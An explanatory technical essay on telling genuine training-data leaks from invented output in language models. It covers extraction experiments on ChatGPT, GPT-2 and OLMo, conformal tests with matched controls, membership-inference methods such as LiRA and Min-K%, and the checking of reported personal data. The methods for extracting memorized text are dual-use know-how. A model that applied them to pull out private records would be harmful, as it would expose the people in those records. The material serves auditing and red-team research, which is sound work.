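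Failed extractions are just as useful for judging leaks. When Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract *A Game of Thrones* from GPT-4.1, the model wrote a scene with the right characters and setting and much the same events. None of it passed the test, and recall was zero. Someone who remembered the book only vaguely could easily have mistaken the scene for the original. A model that knew a company's products and executives could produce a convincing internal memo in the same way.

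As a control, the researchers tried a novel published in July 2025, after all four models' training data ended. As expected, no model could continue even its opening. This is weaker support than it seems, because none of the models could continue the opening of *The Duchess War* either, a 2012 book in a widely used training collection. And since no model got past the opening of the control novel, the researchers never ran the 100-word test on it, so the experiment doesn't measure how often that test accepts text the model had never seen. I don't doubt the main result, since a model wouldn't reproduce 6,000 words of a novel by luck. But a measured false-positive rate would help with passages close to the 100-word minimum. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) uses comparisons with unseen text to set its thresholds.

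### When the search finds nothing

A failed search is much weaker evidence than a successful one. Nasr and colleagues checked 494 ChatGPT outputs by hand and found 150 of them on the web, but only 70 of the 494 had a match in the index. If those 70 are among the 150, as they should be, then 80 of the 424 outputs with no match in the index were copies. Calling every unmatched output a hallucination would have been wrong at least 19% of the time.

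A complete index would remove part of this problem. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that searches the trillions of tokens, all public, used to train the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the tool starts at the beginning of each word in an output and finds the longest run of text from there that occurs in the training data. It then trims runs that end in the middle of a word and drops any run that lies inside a longer one.

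In that review's example, a short biography of a famous singer, the matching runs are roughly five to ten words long, and each could have come from a different page. Such matches don't show that the training data contained this biography, or even that the biography is accurate.

Even a complete index will miss altered copies. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. Each new name interrupts the match, leaving only short fragments that many programs share, so the true source no longer ranks first. A leaked configuration file with a few changed names would presumably be just as hard to trace.

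Conversely, a model may complete a text word for word even though the text wasn't in its training data by the usual definitions. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, a conference talk, argues this and describes the pitfalls of defining membership by shared word sequences. Those definitions vary a good deal. OpenAI looked for a shared run of 50 characters when it tested GPT-4, and Meta looked for eight shared tokens for Llama 3. So a long match is strong evidence that the model did not invent a passage, but somewhat weaker evidence that it trained on the particular document someone has found.

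Some testers ask the model again and treat a different answer as a sign of invention. This works poorly for training data. Nasr and colleagues took the 1,000 longest passages they had extracted from ChatGPT, gave the model everything except the last 50 tokens of each, and asked for the rest. It completed only 3.5% of them exactly. A sister model with less chat training completed 75%, so the text was very likely still there. Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, give a formula from earlier work for the number of attempts a tester needs. If each independent attempt produces the exact text with probability q, then the number of attempts n needed for a probability p of at least one success is

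n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)

If a passage appears in 1% of attempts, a tester needs 230 attempts for a 90% chance of seeing it at least once. Two or three failed attempts are therefore very weak evidence that the model can't reproduce the passage.

### Text that was already public

An index of public text can only confirm that an output matches public text. If a model leaked a private email that was never online, neither Google nor a 9-terabyte index would contain it, and an outsider would get the same empty result as for an invented email. The method is therefore least useful for leaks of text that was never public, which matter most. An outsider with a serious candidate for a leak should probably ask the developer to search the training data, as Carlini and colleagues did with OpenAI.

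Even the confirmed passages may not be leaks. Carlini writes that almost everything his team extracted from ChatGPT was dull boilerplate found in many places online. The extraction is useful as a warning, because a model that repeats its public training data would also repeat patient records if a hospital trained it on them. The books aren't secrets either, since anyone can buy them, and the dispute over them is about copyright.

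Personal details are less clear-cut. In the GPT-2 study, Carlini and colleagues extracted the name, address and phone number of someone who had posted them as contact information for a software project. They regard this as a privacy violation even though the details weren't secret, because the model reproduced them outside the setting they were meant for. GPT-2 also reproduced text that had since disappeared from the original web pages, which made the model one of the main ways to access it.

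I think public text most clearly counts as a leak when it has since been taken down. Someone who takes their address off a website has made it reasonably clear that they no longer want strangers to have it, and a model that still gives it out defeats the purpose of removing it. A model that recites a software license word for word has also memorized it, but nobody needs to respond to that.

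## Ruling out text a model could have predicted

A chatbot asked to repeat a passage word for word will usually do so, whether or not the passage was in its training data. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues tested this on OLMo 2 32B Instruct, an open chat model with public training data. They asked it to repeat the first 50 tokens of 3,000 Wikipedia entries from the training data and 3,000 entries that appeared later. The model repeated 70.1% of the old passages exactly and 70.6% of the new ones.

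If they had tested only the old passages, they could have matched about 2,100 outputs, each 50 tokens long, to the training data. These matches would have been real but not evidence of memorization, because the model was copying from its prompt.

The same mistake can occur in less obvious ways. One published method searches for the shortest prompt that makes a model output a given text, and counts the text as memorized if the prompt is shorter than the text. Cooper and colleagues tried this on Llama 2 13B with a slightly looser criterion for success. They got positive results for a famous quotation from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky and for a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training ended. Brunson's remark was 23 tokens long, and the prompt was 22 tokens long and included several words from the remark.

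Both examples need a matched comparison, which means running the same procedure on similar text that the model cannot have seen. Researchers call a text from the training data a member and any other text a non-member. If the model reproduces non-members as often as members, the procedure provides no evidence of memorization.

### The conformal test

Cooper and colleagues turn this comparison into a statistical test with a false-positive rate that the tester chooses. They call it a conformal test, after a branch of statistics that judges a new case by its rank among known ones. It has four steps:

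1. Choose a set of controls, which are non-members that resemble the candidate in source, format and length. For a passage from an old Wikipedia entry, these could be passages from new entries.
2. Score each control. The score is usually the probability that the model, given the text just before a passage, continues with exactly that passage.
3. Choose an acceptable false-positive rate and use the ranked control scores to set a threshold.
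4. Score the candidate in the same way, and accept it as memorized only if it scores above the threshold.

With N controls, the candidate's p-value is

p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the candidate) / (N + 1)

and the candidate passes if p is no higher than the target rate. Suppose there are 99 controls and the target is 5%. The candidate can pass with up to four controls at or above its score, since (1 + 4)/100 is exactly 5%. In other words, it has to beat the fifth-highest control score, and a tie isn't enough. For a target of 1% it would have to beat all 99. It could never pass at a target below 1%, however high its score, so a stricter test needs more controls.

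If the model never saw the candidate, and the tester chose it in the same way as the controls, its score comes from the same distribution as theirs. It is therefore equally likely to land at any of the 100 ranks and has a 5% chance of landing in the top five. The exposure of a canary relies on the same argument, but a random generator supplies the alternatives.

The test also works for prompts that ask the model to repeat a passage. These prompts raise the scores of the controls as much as the scores of the training passages, so the threshold rises too and hardly anything passes. Testers therefore don't need a rule about which prompts are fair, as long as they treat the controls the same way. If a red team tries fifty prompts on a candidate and keeps the best result, it has to do the same for every control.

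### What the guarantee requires

The controls have to match the candidate, and they have to be text that was not in the training data. If the candidate comes from a form letter and the controls come from literary novels, the controls will be harder to predict, the threshold will be too low, and the form letter may pass even though the model hasn't memorized it. If some controls were in the training data, the threshold will tend to be too high, and the test will miss more memorized text. Poor matching is the more dangerous mistake for anyone worried about false reports of leaks.

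The tester also has to fix the procedure and the target rate before seeing any scores. Even then, the 5% is an average over all the sets of controls the tester might have drawn. For a particular set of 99, the true false-positive rate could easily be anywhere from about 2% to 10%, according to the formula Cooper and colleagues give for independently drawn controls. With 5,000 controls and a target of 0.1%, the range is 0.03% to 0.2%.

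The guarantee applies to each candidate separately, so the chance of a false acceptance grows as a team tests more candidates. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the target rate by the number of candidates. To keep the chance of any false acceptance among 20 candidates to 5%, a team would need at least 399 controls, and with 399, a candidate would have to beat all of them.

A candidate that fails the test may still be memorized text. This prompt may not bring out the memorization, or the model may have memorized the text so weakly that it predicts it only slightly better than ordinary text. The test limits how often text outside the training data passes, but not how often memorized text fails, so a red team should record a failure as inconclusive.

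### Ten tokens of Wikipedia and fifty

The main experiment used the base version of OLMo 2 32B, which has had no chat training. The 5,000 candidates were passages from Wikipedia entries dated between January 2021 and December 2023, when the model's training data ends. The 5,000 controls came from entries dated 2024. The model received 50 tokens of each passage and continued it by adding the most likely next token at every step.

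The model continued 7.54% of the training passages exactly for 10 tokens, compared with a false-positive floor of 1.84% from the controls. For 50 tokens, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%. The 0.04% floor is, if anything, too high, because it rests on a single control that turned out to contain older text.

At 10 tokens, the model's match rate on text it never saw is about 24% of its apparent extraction rate. An audit that attributed every 10-token match to memorization would therefore have included about a quarter that the model could probably have predicted without memorizing them. The comparison doesn't identify any particular match as false, since all 5,000 candidates were in the training data.

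An exact match is a yes-or-no score, which allows only one threshold. The researchers therefore also computed the probability of each continuation, with sampling limited to the 40 most likely tokens at each step. This let them set the false-positive rate themselves, here at about 0.1%:

| | 10 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Training passages continued exactly | 7.54% | 0.74% |
| False-positive floor for exact matches | 1.84% | 0.04% |
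| Probability a passage must exceed to pass at 0.1% | 0.95 | 0.0000089 |
| Training passages that pass, minus the false-positive rate | 1.06% | 2.64% |

Some of the new Wikipedia entries used as controls contain phrases so predictable that a 10-token continuation must be almost certain to count as evidence of memorization. At 50 tokens, nearly 90% of the controls had a probability of exactly zero because at least one of their tokens was not among the 40 most likely, so a probability of one in 100,000 is already remarkable. The model reproduces the longer passages word for word much less often, but testing them reveals more than twice as much memorization.

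Despite their dates, twelve of the 5,000 controls contained text from before 2024, and most of these scored near the top. Removing them raised the memorization estimate for 50 tokens from 0.44% to 3.06% at the strictest setting, where a candidate has to score higher than every control.

### Books by the same author

A tester who has a single document and no population of similar ones can't use the test in this form. For that case, Cooper and colleagues compared whole books, using the base version of Llama 3.1 70B. They paired each of four books from the model's training data with a book by the same author that came out after the training data ended in December 2023. They computed the model's probability for every 50-token passage, given the 50 tokens before it. They then took the highest probability in the newer book, rounded it up to the next power of ten, and used the result as the threshold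 for the older book.

The researchers first had to remove quotations of earlier works from the newer books. *Sunrise on the Reaping*, the control for *The Hunger Games*, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which the model has almost certainly seen. The researchers used Claude to search the web for earlier sources, and a person checked each passage before they removed it.

| Book in the training data | Threshold | Share of the book above it |
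|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | 10⁻²¹ | 68.5% |
| *The Hunger Games* | 10⁻²⁷ | 53.3% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | 10⁻²⁴ | 31.3% |
| *Killer Instinct* | 10⁻²⁴ | almost none |

These results have no false-positive rate, because each threshold is the maximum from one book, and neighboring passages overlap too much to count as independent samples. A second control book might well have contained a more predictable passage. But the results for the first three books don't depend much on the exact threshold. With thresholds 100,000 times higher, the shares were still 55.6%, 46.4% and 28.4%.

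A failed test is weak evidence of where a text came from. The book *Killer Instinct*, for example, was in the training data, yet only one of its passages scored above the threshold.

### Memorized text that nobody could extract

A probability of 10⁻²¹ can be strong evidence that a model memorized a passage, even though no tester would realistically see that passage in a chat window. Luo and colleagues' formula for repeated attempts implies that a tester would need about 3 × 10²¹ queries for a 95% chance of seeing it once, which would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand queries a second.

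Cooper and colleagues therefore propose a narrower definition of extractable memorization. The passage must beat the threshold from a matched comparison, and a fixed procedure must produce it within a stated number of queries with a stated probability. Their example uses 100,000 queries and 95%, which requires a probability of at least about 0.00003 per query. By that definition, 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* is extractable word for word, although 68.5% of it is memorized. If up to five tokens may differ, the extractable share is 18.7%.

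Text that is unlikely to appear in random samples can sometimes be extracted in other ways. A search that keeps many promising continuations at once, using about as much computation as 20 ordinary samples, recovered 1.8% of the book in passages that 100,000 samples would probably have missed. Such a search is possible for someone running an open model, but usually not for users of a commercial chatbot.

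When a red team gets a string out of a model after a few dozen prompts, it knows the string can be extracted but often not whether the model memorized it. A developer who measures probabilities inside the model may instead find a lot of memorized text that no customer could extract. Reporting either result simply as "the model leaks its training data" would omit that memorization is unconfirmed in the first case and that customers can't extract the text in the second, which matters for deciding what to do.

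### Completing text without an exact copy

Other researchers have questioned whether even a long verbatim completion shows that a text was in the training data. The best-known experiment is in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, by Ken Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues. They trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters from scratch on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web text. They then collected 50-token passages that a model could complete exactly from the first 25 tokens, and found 151,598 for the 1.6-billion-parameter model. They deleted these passages from the training data, trained a new model from scratch, and tested it on the same passages.

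| Deleted before retraining | Passages the new model still completed |
|---|---|
| Exact copies only | 40% |
| Any text sharing 20 consecutive tokens with a passage | 8.0% |
| Any text sharing 10 consecutive tokens | 2.6% |
| Any text sharing 5 consecutive tokens | 1.1% |

When only exact copies were deleted, the surviving completions included the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution and many website templates in which only a name or date changes. After the strictest deletion, which removed about 31% of the training data, most of the surviving completions were patterns such as the alphabet or the ten times table. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeats the exact-copy deletion on a newer model, OLMo 2 1B, and notes that many of the passages the model had memorized were software licenses and other boilerplate.

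In a second experiment, Ken Liu and colleagues trained existing models on altered copies of a text too recent to be in their original training data. Some copies had some tokens replaced with random ones, and others had letters randomly switched between upper and lower case. No copy contained a long run of tokens from the original, yet the models learned to complete the original, often word for word.

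Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) argue in *How much do language models memorize?* that output alone doesn't prove memorization, because a model that can add will answer a sum correctly whether or not it has seen that sum before. They trained small models on web text cut into 64-token sequences, then compared how often the models could complete training sequences and 10,000 unseen ones. As the training set grew, the rate for training sequences fell almost to the rate for unseen ones. They concluded that by then all successful extraction came from general patterns the models had learned.

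Cooper and colleagues reply that neither study removed near-duplicates of the training data from the text it treated as unseen. A model trained on a hundred websites that quote the Sixth Amendment has memorized it, even if someone deleted every copy with one particular punctuation from the training data. They therefore define a member of the training data to include any text within a chosen distance of something in it.

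This reply is convincing as an answer to the 40% figure, and Ken Liu and colleagues largely agree with it. They searched the training data for text similar to six surviving passages and found near-duplicates of all six. They report no case in which a model creatively arrived at someone else's text, and they describe a high overlap between passing a completion test and being in the training data. Much of the dispute is about what counts as a member of the training data.

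The reply is harder to assess for Morris and colleagues. They removed duplicates, and did so again after cutting the text, because 1–2% of the sequences would otherwise have been identical. As they describe it, the extra pass removed exact duplicates, so slightly altered copies may well have remained. But their experiment is itself a matched comparison, and it gives the result one would expect when a procedure finds no memorization. That result is also an average, and an average rate near zero is compatible with perfect recall of a few unusual strings, which is the case that matters for secrets. In the same paper, a model with 20 million parameters could reproduce a whole Japanese sentence from its first token, and the passages it had memorized best were typically those with the rarest words.

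The part of the objection that still holds is mostly a limit on what a match proves. If a model completes the confidentiality notice in a company's email, it has probably seen that notice in thousands of other emails, so the completion is no evidence that this company's email was in the training data. A tester can guard against this by using other companies' recent emails as controls, or by testing only the parts that are specific to the email. The second experiment also gives another reason not to conclude much from a search of the training data that finds nothing.

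### Short candidates such as phone numbers

The warning about short matches applies to most reported secrets, which are only a few tokens long. When Cooper and colleagues varied the length of the Wikipedia continuations, the model got a single next token right for 65% of training passages and 58% of controls. At three tokens, the false-positive floor was still about 22%.

These percentages don't carry over to phone numbers. Three tokens of an encyclopedia entry are often predictable from grammar and topic, while the last seven digits of a phone number mostly aren't. A model with no information about those digits would give the correct ones a probability of about one in ten million, so a probability of 1% would stand out even though the number is short. A work email address, by contrast, is often easy to guess. For short strings, predictability matters more than length, and only controls of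 the same kind can measure it.

To test a phone number, a tester could start with 99 people whose numbers cannot have been in the training data. The tester would use the same prompt for each person and record the probability the model assigns to the correct number. These people should resemble the person in the report, especially in how easy their area code is to guess. Each control has to be a person paired with a number, because phone companies reassign numbers and the digits alone may well have been online under a previous owner's name.

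The conformal test only works if someone already knows the correct number for the person in the report. If the number is known only from the model's output, the test is as uninformative as exposure, because an invented number could also beat all 99 controls. The test can't show that a string is real, but once the string is known to be real, it can help distinguish memorization from a lucky guess.

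For strings such as keys and phone numbers, a tester should also normally require an exact match rather than accept a near-duplicate. Ignoring a changed comma makes sense for a page of a novel, but a key with one wrong character doesn't work, and a phone number with one wrong digit belongs to someone else.

Cooper and colleagues did not test any of this on personal data or credentials. Their calibrated results come from encyclopedia entries and books, using base models without chat training and candidates they already knew or had good reason to believe were in the training data. The method also works best with access to the model's probabilities, which companies often don't provide for their chatbots. An outsider can still count how often the correct answer appears for the candidate and for the controls, but will need many queries to detect anything rare.

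## Testing whether a text was in the training data

Training on a text usually makes it slightly more predictable to the model, even if no prompt can get the model to recite it. Membership inference tests for this difference. In principle, it could detect that a model was trained on a confidential contract even if nobody can extract the text, so it seems a natural way to check a reported leak.

The tester needs the exact text and a model that returns the probability of each token in it, as open models and some commercial interfaces do. The tester combines the probabilities into a score and classifies the text as training data if the score passes a threshold.

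### From probabilities to a verdict

The simplest score is the loss, which averages the negative logarithms of the token probabilities:

loss = −(1/n) × [ln P(x₁) + ln P(x₂ given x₁) + … + ln P(xₙ given everything before it)]

A text's loss is the logarithm of its perplexity. If the model gives every token a probability of one half, the loss is 0.69. The loss test classifies a text as training data if its loss is below a threshold. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version that uses the same threshold for every text. This is a serious weakness, because a standard software license has a low loss whether or not the model trained on it, while a list of chemical names may have a high loss even after training.

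A method called Min-K% uses only the tokens that the model found hardest to predict:

Min-K% score = (1/m) × (sum of ln P over the m least likely tokens), where m is K% of n

With K at 20, the score of a 50-token passage is the average log-probability of its ten least likely tokens. As Janicki, Kanoulas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, the idea is that an unseen text should contain a few tokens with very low probability, and a text from the training data should contain fewer. In a customer record, the low-probability tokens might be an unusual surname and the digits of an account number.

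Neither score shows how predictable the text would have been without training on it. One way to find out is to train other models for comparison. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) did this in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, which attacked classifiers built with commercial services from companies such as Google and Amazon. They trained shadow models, which were stand-ins for the target, on data they had chosen, so they knew which records each one was trained on. They then used the shadow models' predictions to train another model to tell whether a record had been in the training data.

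The likelihood-ratio attack, or LiRA, which Carlini and colleagues introduced in 2022, makes the comparison separately for each text. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) describe the steps in *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*:

1. Train many reference models that resemble the target, including the text in the training data of about half of them.
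2. Measure the loss of the text in every reference model.
3. Fit one curve to the losses from the models that trained on the text, and another to the losses from the rest.
4. Measure the loss in the target model, and divide the height of the first curve at that value by the height of the second:

Λ(x) = p_in(loss of x in the target) / p_out(loss of x in the target)

Suppose the loss averages 2.0 in models that trained on the text and 2.1 in models that didn't, and follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both groups. If the target model's loss is 1.95, the likelihood ratio is about 2.7, which is mild evidence of training. About 7% of models that never saw the text would have a loss at least that low. If only 1 in 100 such texts were in the training data, the ratio would raise the probability that this one was from 1% to just under 3%.

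### Why average scores mislead

Researchers often summarize a test by its AUC (how often it ranks a member above a non-member) or average accuracy. Both are poor guides to whether a particular result is trustworthy.

Suppose one test accepts 60% of members and 40% of non-members, while another accepts 10% of members and 0.1% of non-members. On equal numbers of members and non-members, the first test is right 60% of the time and the second only 55%. But if 1% of the texts a team checks are members, the first test's precision is 1.5% and the second's is about 50%. The second test misses most members, but a team could at least act on its positive results by investigating them further.

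It is better to fix a low false-positive rate, such as 1%, and report the share of members (texts that were in the training data) that the test detects. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that LiRA's near-perfect precision fell to much lower levels under realistic conditions, including when few of the candidates were members. It recommends using LiRA to rank texts by risk rather than to identify a few as certain members.

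### Benchmarks that didn't need the model

Early work on language models was optimistic. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), count more than ten new methods in a few months. According to Hayes and colleagues, papers from this period reported AUCs of around 0.8.

Those figures are now mostly of historical interest because of how researchers chose the texts. They usually didn't know what was in the training data, so they treated texts older than the model as members and newer ones as non-members. One popular benchmark, WikiMIA, compared Wikipedia text from before 2017 with text from 2023 or later. The text alone can reveal which group it belongs to, as with an article about a referendum in February 2023. Das, Zhang and Tramèr confirmed the problem in 2024 by beating the best published attacks on several benchmarks with classifiers that used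 only the text, without querying the model. A high AUC on such a benchmark is therefore not evidence that a test detects memorization, as *Excess Separability* (2026) points out.

Tests did far worse when members and non-members came from the same source. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), by Duan and colleagues, drew both groups from The Pile and found that most attacks barely beat guessing. The paper attributes this to language models training on enormous datasets and seeing most texts only about once, and to many texts outside the training data closely resembling texts in it. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) adds that the loss averages over many tokens, most of which carry no sign of membership.

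Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of benchmark design in *OLMo-Detect*, which applies 18 tests to nine kinds of text from the training data of OLMo 2. They matched members and non-members on vocabulary, and on date and quality where possible. A classifier using only the words then scored an AUC of 0.50, no better than chance. The best membership tests, including the zlib comparison from the GPT-2 study, averaged 0.68. When Shi and colleagues deliberately mismatched the two groups, AUCs changed by up to 0.42. The 0.68 average is high largely because of curated math problems, which were unusually easy to detect. On text from the first stage of training, the zlib comparison averaged only 0.59.

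### Strong tests at scale

The weak results could have meant that the tests were bad or that there was little to detect. To find out which, Hayes and colleagues ran LiRA on language models, which required training more than 4,000 of them. The models had between 10 million and 1 billion parameters, and most attacks used 128 reference models.

Attacks on six sizes of model, each trained in the usual way with a single pass through a dataset suited to its size, had AUCs from 0.547 to 0.699. Larger models were not consistently easier to attack. The highest AUC was for a model with 85 million parameters, while the AUC for the largest model was 0.553. Repeating the training data made more difference, raising the AUC for a 140-million-parameter model from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten.

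In one study, researchers trained 127 copies of a model on the same data in different orders and ran a membership test on each, to see how much a verdict on a single text depends on luck. The AUC hardly changed from copy to copy, but many individual verdicts did. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, about 15% of the correct detections were statistically indistinguishable from coin flips, because the test classified the same text as training data for about half of the copies but not for the others. A correct verdict on one of those texts is hardly evidence, because it could easily have gone the other way.

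Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily LiRA, a membership test, detected a text and how easily they could extract it from the model. A negative membership test is therefore a poor reason to dismiss an extraction that someone has confirmed against the original.

In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) used only one reference model, but it was almost ideal. They repeated a late, 50-billion-token stage of the Allen Institute for AI's training of OLMo 2 1B, using the same data in the same order. The only planned change was to swap in 7,814 documents. Each came from a pair matched for source, length and difficulty, with a coin flip deciding which document to swap in and which to hold back. They could then use the Allen Institute's own model to measure how predictable each document would have been without the swap.

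The main results cover 4,832 pairs of documents that the model had not seen before this stage. Without a reference model, the loss test had an AUC of 0.519 and Min-K% had an AUC of 0.527. The table shows how much each reference model helped when the score was the difference between its loss and the tested model's loss.

| Reference model | AUC | Members detected at a 1% false-positive rate, with a separate threshold for each kind of document | Pairs needed to detect training on a collection |
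|---|---|---|---|
| Published version from before this stage | 0.603 | 2.8% | 87 |
| Model trained on the same data in another order | 0.745 | 8.2% | 14 |
| Almost identical model without the documents | 0.767 | 16.5% | 13 |

With one threshold for all documents, the test detected only 3.8% of members (documents in the training data), even with the best reference model. If 0.2% of the tested documents were members, more than 99% of positive results would be wrong. Training on a document once raised the probability of a typical token in it by about 2%, but the differences between pairs varied by more than that.

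With separate thresholds, the best reference model detected 52% of posts from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, which are often short and formulaic, but only 5.5% of full scientific papers. Repetition also raised the detection rate for papers, from 6% after one appearance to 41% after four and 79% after eight, although the figures for repeated papers come from only about 100 pairs each. About 89% of the average effect remained after chat training.

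These experiments show that training leaves a real trace that tests needing little compute mostly miss. But they don't make verdicts on single texts reliable, and few outsiders could repeat them. Running LiRA on a commercial model would require training a similar model a hundred times, and Banaei and colleagues needed published training data and a published recipe. A tester has an easier option when a company has fine-tuned an open model. In *AI Safety*, a report on fine-tuned medical models, Savine (2024) suggests that the original model can serve as the reference.

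### Can a membership test prove anything?

Zhang and colleagues argue that a membership test can't provide convincing evidence that a commercial model trained on an arbitrary text. The false-positive rate that matters is

FPR = probability that the test accepts x, given that the model trained without x

where the probability covers the randomness of training. Measuring it would require removing x from the training data and retraining the model, probably many times. An outsider doesn't know the data or the full training procedure and couldn't afford the computing.

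Testers usually estimate the test's false-positive rate from how often it accepts other texts that the model hasn't seen. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which this estimate is badly wrong. Suppose a model that never trained on a text x gives it a loss of 0 half the time and 1 otherwise, depending on chance events in training, but always gives other unseen texts a loss of 1. A test that accepts any loss below 0.5 never accepts the other texts, so its false-positive rate appears to be zero, even though the true rate for x is 50%.

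A matched comparison avoids this problem by guaranteeing only an average false-positive rate over candidates chosen in the same way as the controls. But the controls still have to be comparable to the candidates. One proposal is to compare scientific papers from the month before a model's cutoff date with papers from the month after. Zhang and colleagues object that the developer may have collected its papers years earlier, in which case neither group was in the training data. Developers also sometimes add newer data without changing the official cutoff date.

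Zhang and colleagues accept random canaries, watermarks and long verbatim extractions as sound evidence. For extraction, they estimate the false-positive rate as roughly

FPR ≲ number of prompts tried / number of plausible outputs

if all the outputs are about equally likely beforehand. A tester who tries 100 prompts and gets a known string that had a million equally plausible alternatives has a false-positive rate of about 1 in 10,000. Like exposure, the formula only works for a target that the tester fixed in advance.

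Banaei and colleagues partly answer the objection for small open models. They could compare versions of the same model trained with and without the documents, and a reference model trained in a different order was almost as good as the ideal one. So for these models, researchers can at least estimate what would have happened without a text. But Banaei and colleagues could still identify few individual documents, which suggests that the weak signal is as much of an obstacle as the unknown false-positive rate.

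Another response is to control the share of positive verdicts that are false. *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2025) proposes a wrapper that does this for existing tests. This can make the list of flagged documents more trustworthy, but may leave it nearly empty. Banaei and colleagues aimed for at most 5% of positive verdicts to be false, on a pool in which half the documents were members (documents in the training data). Their standard score identified no members. A score that allowed for the noise in each document identified about 54 of the 4,832 members, along with about 3 non-members.

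### Evidence from whole collections

Dataset inference, which Maini and colleagues applied to language models in 2024, tests whether a collection of texts was in the training data, rather than a single text. It combines several weak scores for each text and compares the results with those for texts that the owner held back, such as unpublished drafts. A difference too small to show whether one document was in the training data can become clear over many.

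Banaei and colleagues' results support this. With their best reference model and a 5% false-positive rate, 13 matched pairs were enough for an 80% chance of detecting that a model was trained on the collection. This is the best reply to the claim that membership tests prove nothing, but the test needs a good reference model and held-back texts of the same kind. When they compared 13 scientific papers they had never added to the training data with Stack Exchange posts, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials, a kind of error that a larger collection doesn't correct.

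Training on other scientific papers did more to make each paper predictable to the model than training on that paper itself. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) describes a similar problem, in which tests often classified texts or images as training data when they merely resembled something in it.

Zhang and colleagues also object to using drafts because publishing a text changes what other people write, so the draft and the published version are no longer comparable. Suppose J.K. Rowling had chosen her hero's name at random between Harry Potter and Leo Osborne. A model trained on none of her books would still assign the published version a higher probability, because it would have been trained on reviews, encyclopedia entries and fan pages about Harry Potter.

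This objection is weaker for private records, which few people quote or discuss. A company that suspects a developer of training on its email archive could reasonably try dataset inference if it had comparable emails that the developer could not have obtained. But a positive result would apply to the archive as a whole and wouldn't show that the model had memorized a particular password in one of the emails.

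### One reported string and a closed interface

A tester who has one suspicious string from a commercial chatbot can use almost none of these methods. Most need token probabilities, which chatbots normally don't return, and the strongest also need a reference model.

Janicki and colleagues tested methods that need only the chatbot's replies. In one, they hid a name in a passage and asked the model to fill it in. In another, they asked the model to pick the real passage from a list that included three paraphrases. On six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, every method had an AUC of about 0.5, which is no better than chance. These models are now old, and the researchers used dates to infer which texts were in the training data, so some texts they counted as included may not have been. But the task may not be easier with newer models. With the more advanced models in the study,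 the methods flagged more texts that were counted as training data but also more that were not, presumably because these models were better at working out the answer.

Short secrets are hard to test for, even with access to probabilities. *EL-MIA* (2025) tests for single sensitive items within a text. On a model with 410 million parameters, the loss test had an AUC of 0.513 and the best method reached 0.579. At a 5% false-positive rate, that method detected only 8% of members.

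There is a more basic problem when the string came from the model itself. Naseh and Mireshghallah (2025) found in *Synthetic Data Can Mislead Evaluations* that membership tests tend to accept machine-written text as training data, even when a different model wrote it. An invented password is machine-written text, so a positive result may only confirm that a language model produced it. A negative result doesn't rule out a leak either, because the string may have come from the context or from another user's session. (Testing for a suspected system prompt is an easier problem, since a tester may be able to run the same model with and without it.)

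Membership inference can't show whether the string is real, and it provides very little evidence about whether the string was in the training data. It is more useful to look for the original or ask whoever would hold it. If someone finds a longer document that contains the string, the tester can try to extract other distinctive passages from that document. Success would be much stronger evidence than a membership score.

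## Reported personal data

Personal data is harder to judge than an access key, which is a single string that its issuer can verify. A report of personal data usually contains several items and a claim that they belong to the same person. Suppose a chatbot gives a real woman's name, a phone number in use and a street address that exists. Each item would pass a separate check, even if the number belongs to a stranger and the woman has never lived at the address. Such output is a leak only if the link between the items is real, and the model may have invented that link even when every item is genuine.

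Even a correct link doesn't show that the model held a record of the person, because a real detail can reach the output in several ways:

| Origin | Example | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of a training record | The model continues a contact page that it trained on | The original page exists, and the model rarely guesses such details for people it never saw |
| Inference from a pattern | The model builds a work email address from a name and an employer | The model does about as well for people it never saw |
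| Copying from the prompt | The prompt contains a fax number that differs from the phone number by one digit | The prompt and the output overlap |
| Live web search | The chatbot looks the person up while answering | The answer cites a page, or changes when search is off |
| Chance collision | The model makes up a number that is in use | The number's owner has no connection to the name |

The developer has to care which of these happened, even if the person whose number appears does not. Deleting a page from the training data, for example, doesn't stop the model from working out an address from a name.

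### From the surrounding text or from the name

Huang, Shao and Chang (2022), in *Are Large Pre-Trained Language Models Leaking Your Personal Information?*, distinguished memorization from association, and later work still uses this distinction. They tested models on email addresses from the Enron emails, because such addresses are easy to find automatically and were already public. Memorization meant that a model completed an address from the text that came before it in the training data, and association meant that it produced the address from the owner's name. The models leaked addresses through memorization but could rarely connect an address to its owner. They concluded that the risk to any specific person was low.

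The models are now old, but the distinction between memorization and association still matters for red teams. A tester who asks for a named person's address is testing whether the model associates the name with the address. A study that prompts the model with its own training text provides little evidence of how often such a request yields the real address.

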